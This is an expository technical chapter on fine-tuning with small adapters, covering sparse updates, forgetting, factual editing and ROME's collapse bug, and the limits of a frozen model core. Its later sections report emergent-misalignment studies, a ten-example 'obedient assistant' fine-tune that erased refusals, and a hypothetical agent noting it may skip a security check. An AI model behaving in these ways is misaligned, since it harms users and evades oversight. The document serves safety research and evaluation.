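Training very few numbers can also improve a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers (26 bytes) to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, better at solving school mathematics problems.

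Their method keeps the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix W and computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V contain the two strongest output directions, singular values and input directions of W, respectively. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, scaled by a trained number in v. Suppose that W's two largest singular values are 8 and 4, and that there is a single P, with 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Setting v to 0.1 changes the two singular values to 8.8 and 3.6.

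The same 13 trained numbers control the changes to all 196 weight matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, seven in each of its 28 layers. The update to each matrix has rank at most 2, but together the updates change billions of weights.

Morris and colleagues trained these numbers with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training even one number raised it by about four points.

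The model could already solve most of the problems, so training the 13 numbers improved an ability it already had. The size of the gain also depends on the test setup. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different evaluation procedure, the same model gained only 3.6 points on GSM8K, from 88.2% to 91.8%. Its average across that experiment's six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights.

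*Supervised training*, in which a model learns to reproduce solutions written in advance, needed updates with 100 to 1,000 times as many numbers as reinforcement learning for similar performance. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to fit every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is in the rewards. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most one bit, so the four answers the model generated for each GSM8K problem provided at most four bits per problem in each pass through the data.

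This explanation is a hypothesis. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems before, and Llama models improved less with so few trained numbers. The experiments tested only mathematics, so they do not show how the 13 numbers affect answers on other subjects.

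### Which entries an adapter trains

Sehanobish and Lovering isolated the effect of choosing different parameters to train. They attached a LoRA to every linear layer, froze the random matrix A, and trained only a small subset of the entries in B. They chose the subset either at random or by measuring gradients on about 50 training examples before training began. The gradient method selected entries whose gradients consistently had the same sign across those examples. They then trained every adapter with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

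| Model and test | Original model | Random entries | Entries chosen by gradient | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 9.5% | 9.8% | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 43.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 87.6% |

The subsets had 10,000 entries for the smaller model (about 0.05% of the entries in B) and 50,000 for the larger one. With 10,000 chosen entries, the smaller model matched or slightly exceeded full LoRA, while the same number of random entries gave almost no improvement.

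The starting score of 9.5% may understate what the model could do, because elsewhere the paper gives its original GSM8K score as 44.5%. With that baseline, the gain would be about 20 points instead of 55, and the 9.8% score for random entries would mean that training had damaged the model. The gap between random and chosen entries does not depend on the baseline, and the same pattern appears on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems.

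Sehanobish and Lovering also used the text of 100 problems to measure how much the outputs changed in the MATH-500 runs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.28 to 0.32 with chosen entries and 0.004 with random ones. The chosen entries produced more than seventy times the divergence, although the random entries had moved by a similar total amount. By the rule for small updates, most of this difference must come from sensitivity.

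The researchers attribute the failure of random entries to noise in reinforcement learning. Gradients at successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, so most entries moved back and forth without consistent progress. In supervised training, successive gradients were much more alike, and the choice of entries made little difference. After supervised training on general instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks with random entries, 62.1% with the better of two gradient-based choices and 62.4% with full LoRA.

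Noise can explain why random entries learned little, but not why moving them changed the outputs so little. In reinforcement learning, the average squared movement of chosen entries was 1.4 to 2.1 times that of random ones. By the rule for small updates, if the outputs were equally sensitive to both, moving the chosen entries would cause at most about twice as much divergence as moving the random ones.

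Random entries failed here, although Morris and colleagues succeeded with random matrices. A likely reason is that each of their 13 numbers changes whole matrices along their strongest directions, while a random entry of B affects only one coordinate of one layer's output. They also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the Qwen models in the table had not.

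In the 3B and 7B Qwen models, 70% to 98% of the chosen entries were in the first five layers, but the predictions changed most in the late layers. Sehanobish and Lovering located these changes with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer. Small early changes had grown as they passed through the frozen layers, so restricting an update to a few layers does not confine its effects to them.

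Training fewer entries sometimes helped preserve a related skill. After training on GSM8K, full LoRA lowered the 3B model's MATH-500 score from 49.0% to 34.2%, while an adapter with 10,000 chosen entries raised it to 53.8%. In the 7B model, however, full LoRA raised the MATH-500 score by 11.2 points. A small update can therefore cause less forgetting than a large one, but these experiments do not show that it always will.

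### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged, even when all of them are trainable. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning changes 5% to 30% of the weights, compared with 85% to 95% for supervised training. The changed weights are spread across nearly all layers, and the updates have almost full rank. The paper gets the names of several algorithms wrong, so its exact figures may be unreliable. But Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mukherjee and others that also found changes concentrated in a small part of the network, and that training this part alone could match full training.

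Balashov suggests that this sparsity may explain why reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the sparsity in its own experiments had a simpler cause, rounding. Many developers store weights in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. The next number above 1 in this format is about 1.0078, so if a training step adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1.

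When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in a more precise 32-bit format, the weight updates were no longer sparse, but the models performed just as well. In their experiments, the number of unchanged weights therefore depended on the numerical format and provided little information about behavior. The updates had full rank with every training method they tested.

Rounding may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues list other explanations from recent work, including the choice of optimizer and training on text close to what the model already produces. They add an explanation based on the Fisher matrix. For each weight i, they prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

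|gᵢ| ≤ C√Fᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of F. The factor C depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning, it measures how much the rewards vary among the model's answers to the same prompt.

For the same C, the expected gradient is at most 0.01C for a weight with sensitivity 0.0001 and at most 10C for a weight with sensitivity 100. A weight can therefore have a large expected gradient only if the outputs are sensitive to it. The bound applies to a single step and does not determine how far a weight moves over a whole training run.

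To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues measured the sensitivity of each weight in Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training. The most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the weights with the largest 1% of gradients, compared with an expected 1% for a random subset of the same size. They then used reinforcement learning to train only the most sensitive 0.1% of weights, which gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights. Training the most sensitive 5% gave 99%. Training random subsets of the same sizes did much worse.

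These results make a low count of changed weights less reassuring, because the outputs may be most sensitive to the few weights that change. Comparisons between training methods also show that smaller weight changes don't always mean the model learned less. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short corrections to the faulty parts of its own attempts. Qwen3-8B's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 31.8% to 48.0%, compared with 42.4% for the best competing method. The new method moved the weights less than that competitor did and visibly changed fewer of them.

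### Weight change and KL divergence as predictors of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared measures of weight change with measures of output change. They first trained a small image network on two tasks, judging whether handwritten digits were even or odd and classifying pictures of clothing. They then continued training on digits alone, using many settings, and recorded how much accuracy the network lost on clothing.

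For each measure, they fitted a curve to the results and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model on the digit task | 0.96 |
| Sum of the absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

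Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones caused a lot. Rank and sparsity had no predictive value in this experiment because every update was full-rank and, in 32-bit precision, none was sparse.

One might have expected the Fisher-weighted measure to do better, since Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task. Under the rule for small updates, the full matrix gives the divergence on those inputs. The result may be weak because training moved the weights too far for the rule to be accurate, or because a weighted sum over individual weights leaves out their interactions.

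The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained the model on new tasks (mathematics, science questions and software tool use) and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, which is lower than in the small network but still substantial.

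Their explanation is that reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the small network sees an even digit and assigns 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "7", and that any even digit counts as correct. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". Supervised training might instead use "8" as the label every time. Both results are always correct, but the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 in the first case and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct distribution with the smallest such divergence. (This is the divergence with p and q exchanged, which predicted forgetting slightly less well, with an R² of 0.93.)

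Another test suggests that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm. The researchers calculated which correct labels for the digit task would keep the divergence smallest and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. Reinforcement learning again produced smaller divergences and less forgetting than supervised training. But across all the models, methods and datasets tested, the correlation was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Each divergence estimate used just 100 examples, which may have weakened the correlation.

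Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on the new task should damage old abilities, and they did not test the largest models. Their measure is useful to developers because it requires no data from old tasks, which are too numerous to list. But it covers only inputs from the new task, where the developer wants behavior to change. A small divergence there does not limit how much the outputs change on inputs outside the scope.

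## How changes trained on a few cases reach other cases

A developer usually trains an update on examples of the behavior that should change, and these examples include little of the behavior that should stay the same. The update's effect on other inputs depends on how the frozen network represents them. Inputs that seem unrelated to a person can share internal directions, and an update that acts on a shared direction changes the outputs for all of them.

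### Why a general change can be simpler than a conditional one

Suppose a developer wants a model to more often recommend seeing a doctor, but only when the user asks a medical question. The update adds b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ to the recommendation's logit, where b₁ and b₂ are trained numbers and the frozen layers compute the features x₁ and x₂. The feature x₁ is 1 for every input, while x₂ is t for medical questions and 0 for all others, so t measures how clearly the frozen layers mark a question as medical.

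Raising the logit by 4 on every input takes one number, b₁ = 4. Raising it only on medical questions requires b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 4/t. If t is zero, no values of b₁ and b₂ can do this, and training would first have to build a detector for medical questions in an earlier layer.

If the training data contain only medical questions, both solutions fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes b₁ and b₂ in the proportion 1 to t and stops at the smallest update that fits, b₁ = 4/(1 + t²) and b₂ = 4t/(1 + t²), which generally differs from both solutions. This update raises the logit by 4 on medical questions and by 4/(1 + t²) on everything else.

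| Medical feature, t | Rise on other questions | Size of the trained update | Size of a medical-only update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.79 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.58 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 3.98 | 40 |

When the medical feature is weak, nearly the whole change spreads to other subjects, and the medical-only update has to be many times larger. The developer could still obtain that update by adding questions on other subjects to the training data, with their original logits as targets.

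*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in terms of description length. In its theory, a learner that prefers simple models chooses a complex rule that depends on the environment only when there are enough data for the rule's better predictions to save more bits than it takes to describe the rule. If a detector takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, it shortens the total description only after 10,000 examples. If every example comes from inside the scope, the detector saves nothing, however many examples there are.

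### Editing a single fact

Factual edits are a convenient test because their intended scope is easy to state. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, a method that changes one fact with a rank-one update to one matrix. They disrupted a model's processing of a subject's name, restored one internal state at a time, and checked which states brought back the right answer. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, were especially important.

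ROME treats the second matrix W of such a block as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k* is the vector of hidden units at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several preceding texts. An optimizer finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C records how strongly keys from ordinary text use each direction. For k*, the output changes from Wk* to v*, as intended. Any other key k receives the same change multiplied by

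k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*.

For example, suppose k* = (10, 3), another subject has the key (10, 0), and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The first coordinate is large for most subjects, and the second is more specific. The other subject then receives 10% of the change. Without C, it would receive 100/109, or about 92%. The weighting reduces the effect on other subjects but doesn't eliminate it unless the numerator is zero.

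To measure these side effects, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert. For each statement, they ask the model about other subjects that share the original answer. If an edit makes the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The *neighborhood score* is the share of these questions on which the model gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one.

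For GPT-2 XL, this score was 78.1% before editing, 75.4% after ROME, and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. An older test on randomly chosen facts barely distinguished the methods, which all scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for the unedited model. Meng and colleagues concluded that the older test was not a sensitive measure of damage, because side effects are most likely on related subjects.

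### Other facts about the same subject

The neighborhood score covers other subjects, but an edit can also disturb other facts about the edited subject. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested what should change after an edit and what should not. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also name that sibling when the question uses Prince's full name or asks about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should still name his existing sister and his mother correctly.

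After a ROME edit, GPT-2 gave the right answer to only 37.6% of the questions about the subject's unaffected attributes, such as Prince's mother. Two other editing methods scored 34.4% and 39.1%. These figures cover only successful edits and questions that the model could answer before the edit.

ROME's design helps explain this. In a prompt that begins with the subject's name, the key at the end of the name cannot depend on the words that follow. ROME therefore makes the same change at that position for questions about Prince's mother and Prince's siblings, and any difference in its effect has to arise in later layers. Meng and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the model's description of the subject close to the original, but it covers only one kind of prompt.

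Edits were also too narrow in some respects. Among 200 failures of ROME on GPT-2, the model gave the old answer in 27%, avoided answering in 31%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 42%. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. For popular subjects, LLaMA with 7 billion weights correctly answered 78.0% of the questions about unaffected attributes with this method and 20.6% after ROME. The one added sentence still disturbed about a fifth of these answers, although it changed no weights.

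*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripple effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. These correlations need not match what people think of as related, so an evaluator who chooses test questions by their meaning may miss some of the facts that an edit changes.

### When one edit ruins the model

A ROME edit can also destroy a model's general abilities. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model and counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. That happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama2-7b, or between 0.1% and 0.4% of the dataset. The worst edit to GPT-J raised perplexity from 50 to 184,391 and lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61%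 to zero.

The usual locality score, which measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, could miss the damage. An edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to 6,275 but received a perfect score. An edit that moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto scored zero but left perplexity unchanged.

A programming fault caused much of this. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced such edits to irregularities in ROME's code and reported no collapse in long series of edits with their corrected version. Yang's group independently found the same fault and explained it in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024). The code used the averaged key in some parts of the formula and the key of the name without preceding text in others, so the denominator was a product of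 two different vectors and could be close to zero.

In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones, a difference large enough to make an update 240 times as large. The affected subjects were nearly all single tokens at the start of the prompt, where keys differ greatly from those at later positions. Using the averaged key throughout kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity below 71, but only 5% of the formerly destructive edits then succeeded, because the test prompts still produced the unusual first-token key. Putting random text before those prompts raised the success rate to 100%.

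The fault remained in common software for years. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting edits, used a popular editing toolkit to insert the claim that China is in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold.

The correction explains why single ROME edits caused collapse, but other editing methods can also damage a model. After 107 ordinary edits in a row with ROME, Llama2-7b had a perplexity of 37.5, almost the same as before. Perplexity reached about 2,170 with a fine-tuning method, even though that method limits how far each weight can move, and about 44,600 with MEND, which trains a second network to predict the edits. The destructive and harmless ROME edits all had rank one and each changed a single matrix, so neither rank nor location distinguished them.

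### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's behavior on many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

A small update can produce the effect. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one adapter trained on bad advice in a narrow domain. Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the result in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) with a rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained only on risky financial advice. The adapter also changed the model's answers to harmless questions on other subjects.

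Such an adapter can push the model's activations along only one direction where it is attached. Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a direction associated with misaligned answers from a model with this kind of adapter. Adding the direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment. Removing it from the adapted model reduced misalignment, as did removing it from two other models trained on different data. This suggests the direction already affected answers on many subjects before the adapter was trained, and that the adapter made the model use it more.

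Models trained on different subjects share some of the attention heads that contribute most to misaligned answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks heads by this contribution in three separately trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three versions.

But the directions from different training sets overlap only partly. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared the directions from four training sets after correcting for the directions in which activations vary most. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice scored 0.27. The other five pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.12.

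### The narrow solution and the general one

In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same otherwise, but that training on the bad advice alone makes it behave badly on many subjects. To get the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on data from other subjects.

They then found that the general solution was more efficient than the other, meaning that it reached a lower training loss with a change of the same size. It was also more stable, meaning that random disturbances to the trained change raised the loss less. The general solution had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text too, which fits the idea that pretraining had already made this direction useful.

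The medical example with two features shows how this could happen. The general solution uses a feature that every input shares. The narrow solution must use a weaker feature that separates medical questions from the rest, so it needs a larger change to reach the same loss. Like the added non-medical questions, the KL penalty pushes training to distinguish the cases. In a real model, the features are unknown and the layers are not linear, so the example illustrates the measurements but does not derive them.

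Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without such a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule clearly improved the model's conduct on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. Training also shifted the model's internal representations of the training prompts and of unrelated prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike where the representations had overlapped more before training.

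### More parameters and less spread

If a narrow solution requires more capacity than a general one, an adapter with too little capacity might be more likely to learn the general one. Drake and Eberstadt found some evidence for this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Betley's insecure code and asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Averaged over four training runs, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when it was trained with a rank-32 LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning.

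Raising the adapter's rank reduced the spread to other questions.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

In this experiment, the update with the fewest trainable parameters had the widest effect on behavior. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter uses the existing misalignment direction as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn the coding habit separately. The direction of the training gradient supports this. Moving toward the misalignment direction reduced the loss on insecure code at the start of training, but made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

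The result may not hold generally. Each rank in the table comes from one training run, and the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank may not be the only cause. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no peak at low rank. In another comparison, the training data mattered more than the method. Training on bad medical advice produced 25.1% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. Adding parameters therefore does not reliably keep an update from affecting other cases. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that fitting openly harmful advice already moves a model close to general misalignment, so extra capacity does not help.

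Other details of the data can change the result. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice restored their misaligned model and protected it against further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that are similar in functional structure to the training prompts. Researchers have reproduced the broad effect in many models but still disagree about its cause.

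### Forgetting less

There is also good evidence that low-rank adapters preserve abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) trains models on code or mathematics with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then tests abilities outside the training subject. After instruction training on code, the models scored 0.509 with a rank-64 LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After instruction training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.567 with a rank-256 LoRA and 0.559 with full fine-tuning.

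*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, which suggests that learning less is not the only reason LoRA forgets less. The advantage depends on the training settings, and at high learning rates LoRA forgot more. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), an ordinary LoRA still substantially lowered performance on the model's earlier subjects, and penalizing changes that would strongly affect performance on those subjects recovered about four percentage points.

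Factual edits can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. After the 107 ordinary ROME edits, Llama2-7b scored 36.8% on part of MMLU, down from 36.9%, and 78.0% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, down from 78.5%. Yet in the original LLaMA, a similar model of the same size, ROME preserved only 20.6% of the tested attributes of popular subjects that the edits should not have changed. Benchmarks can miss such changes because few of their questions concern the subject of an edit.

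### What benchmarks can miss

Forgetting removes abilities, whereas emergent misalignment can change how a model uses its abilities without removing any. LoRA can therefore preserve more abilities than full fine-tuning and still spread a bad disposition further. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model's internal activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapter did, but produced far fewer misaligned answers.

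Multiple-choice benchmarks can understate a collapse like OLMo-7B's, and they give little information about such a disposition. Some safety tests can also miss it. Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The trained model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its handling of harmful requests had changed little.

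Low rates also make the change hard to notice. In Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison, the LoRA trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, while a control trained on secure code did so 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who read 20 answers from the first model would have about an even chance of seeing no misaligned answers. A rise from 0.1% to 3.4% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.03 per answer, which could average as little as 0.00015 per token in a 200-token answer.

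An evaluator therefore has to ask open-ended questions outside the training subject and compare the answers with the original model's. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that does this for eight kinds of misaligned behavior. It pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one on the same subject, so that evaluators can separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning. It also reports ability, coherence and refusals separately, because one can change without the others changing.

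## What a frozen core guarantees by itself

Freezing the core guarantees that a developer can recover the original model, as long as the add-on is in a separate file. If the program stops loading an adapter's matrices A and B, each layer uses only the original W again, and every output has its original probability. The software described in Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* lets developers load, switch and delete adapters.

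### Rounding after a merge

Developers often *merge* an adapter instead, which means storing the sum W + BA as an ordinary matrix. The merged model avoids the extra multiplication, but the program has to round the sum to the file's number format, which can destroy information about W. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart. If a weight is 0.001 and the update adds 0.5, the sum, 0.501, rounds to 0.5, and subtracting the update later gives 0. Subtraction usually works when the update is small compared with the weight, but only a saved copy of the original file guarantees recovery.

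Rounding can also erase the update. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, trained an adapter for NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of a rounding step in bfloat16, so most weights rounded back to their old values. After merging, the change to the weights was 34% as large as the trained update and pointed in a considerably different direction. In a mixed-precision version of the model, with weights stored in as few as 4 bits, 7% of the update's size survived, and the 4-bit weights did not change. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) describes a merge into a 4-bit model that left accuracy at 75.6%, close to the unadapted model's 74.0%.

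Sandha and colleagues solved this by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that training optimized the part of the update that remains after rounding. An ordinary LoRA trained on the same data lost most of its benchmark gains when they merged it.

### What removal leaves behind

Removing an add-on does not undo what the model did while using it. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists parts of an AI agent besides the weights that can change during use: the text in its context window, its memory banks, its tools and the program that runs it. Suppose an agent with a faulty add-on writes in its notes that it is allowed to skip a security check. After the developer removes the add-on, the original model reads the note and may skip the check too. Removing the add-on also does not recall emails the agent sent or restore files it deleted.

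Removal is also all or nothing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts deleting a harmful document from a model's library, which is easy, with removing a harmful pattern from its weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably. A separate add-on makes it easy to remove everything the model learned from a thousand conversations, but removing what it learned from one of them is as hard as it would be without the add-on, unless the developer saved a version from before that conversation.

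### Requests served without the add-on

A developer can attach an add-on to only some requests. Requests without it run on the original weights and get the original probabilities. If the scope S is the set of requests that receive the add-on, the update is therefore behaviorally local with ε = 0. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes such a system, in which a single read-only core serves every generation of adapters and the adapter adds 42 megabytes.

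The rest of the system has to be separate as well. Requests without the add-on can still change if they share a memory bank with requests that use it, or if the program reuses intermediate results computed with the add-on attached. The guarantee does not cover requests that receive the add-on. If a company attaches a customer-service adapter to every conversation, the adapter may change the answer to any question a customer asks.

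### Knowledge that stays in the weights

A frozen core still contains all the knowledge it had before, but the adapted model may not use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, showed how far a model's accuracy can drop while it still stores the relevant knowledge, even when training changes all the weights.

Researchers invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, which it did almost perfectly. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen, its accuracy on the original people fell to about 10% within 150 steps.

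To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the facts in the test, so the model could answer correctly only if its weights still contained them. Accuracy was nearly 100% for models from the first 150 steps and 96% for the model at the end of training. Zheng and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*. In their account, the model had kept the knowledge but lost its *task alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

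They found a similar pattern in safety behavior. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back up to about 99%. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people, because refusing is simple enough that the model might have learned it anew from ten examples.

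Either way, a user who asked for something harmful between the two rounds of training would have got it. Kishore's LoRA likewise damaged the model's answers even though the core was frozen. Retention does offer a good chance of easy repair, and if the add-on is separate, removing it is enough.

Freezing only part of a model gives incomplete protection. When Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers during the last stage of training, accuracy on the original people was 44% instead of 11%. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions worked better, giving 77%. In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom six layers cut the rate of harmful answers from 99.8% to about 1%, but freezing only three left it at about 80%. Zheng and colleagues stress that they do not offer this as a defense against attacks.

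### The worst case for a small update

A developer might hope to prove that a small enough update cannot change the outputs much. Suppose that an adapter changes the output of its own layer by at most δ, and that each later layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most K. After one more layer, the adapted and original vectors differ by at most Kδ, after two by at most K²δ, and after L layers by at most

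K^L δ.

If several layers have adapters, their contributions add up.

K = 2 is a natural value for a layer with a residual stream, which outputs x + block(x). If two inputs differ by v and the block's outputs also differ by v, the sums differ by 2v. With 32 later layers, the bound is 2³²δ, or about 4.3 billion times δ.

Suppose the last matrix does not enlarge the difference further. If no logit changes by more than c, the KL divergence for one prediction is at most c²/2, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows c = 0.2. The adapter could then change its own layer's output by at most 0.2/2³², or about 0.00000000005. Rounding a number near 1 to bfloat16 can change it by tens of millions of times that amount.

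More careful bounds have the same weakness. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved that for a ReLU network with d weight matrices, the output changes by at most

e · B · (‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖) · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖.

Here e is about 2.718, B is the greatest length of an input, Uᵢ is the change to the matrix Wᵢ, and ‖·‖ is a matrix's largest singular value. The bound requires each ‖Uᵢ‖ to be at most ‖Wᵢ‖/d. With 32 matrices whose largest singular value is 2, inputs of length 1, and changes of 0.1%, the bound is about 370 million, or 9% of the greatest possible length of the network's output. This would be informative if real outputs came near that maximum.

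In practice, changes seem to stay far below the bound. Ordinary attention has no value of K that holds for all inputs, so Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, modified the transformer and limited its weights to make a bound possible. Their bound covers changes to a model's input, but a change to an early layer's weights also reaches the later layers as a change to their input. For a model with 145 million weights to match the usual 39.4% accuracy at predicting the next token, the bound on the whole network had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. A model with a bound of 10 reached only 21.2%. Yet the largest activation in the more accurate model, over 393,000 tokens of text, was 160.

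The gap between 160 and 10²⁶⁴ means that this kind of bound cannot distinguish a harmless update from a destructive one. Small updates are not necessarily safe, because deleting one super weight can ruin a model.

### Counting the possible models

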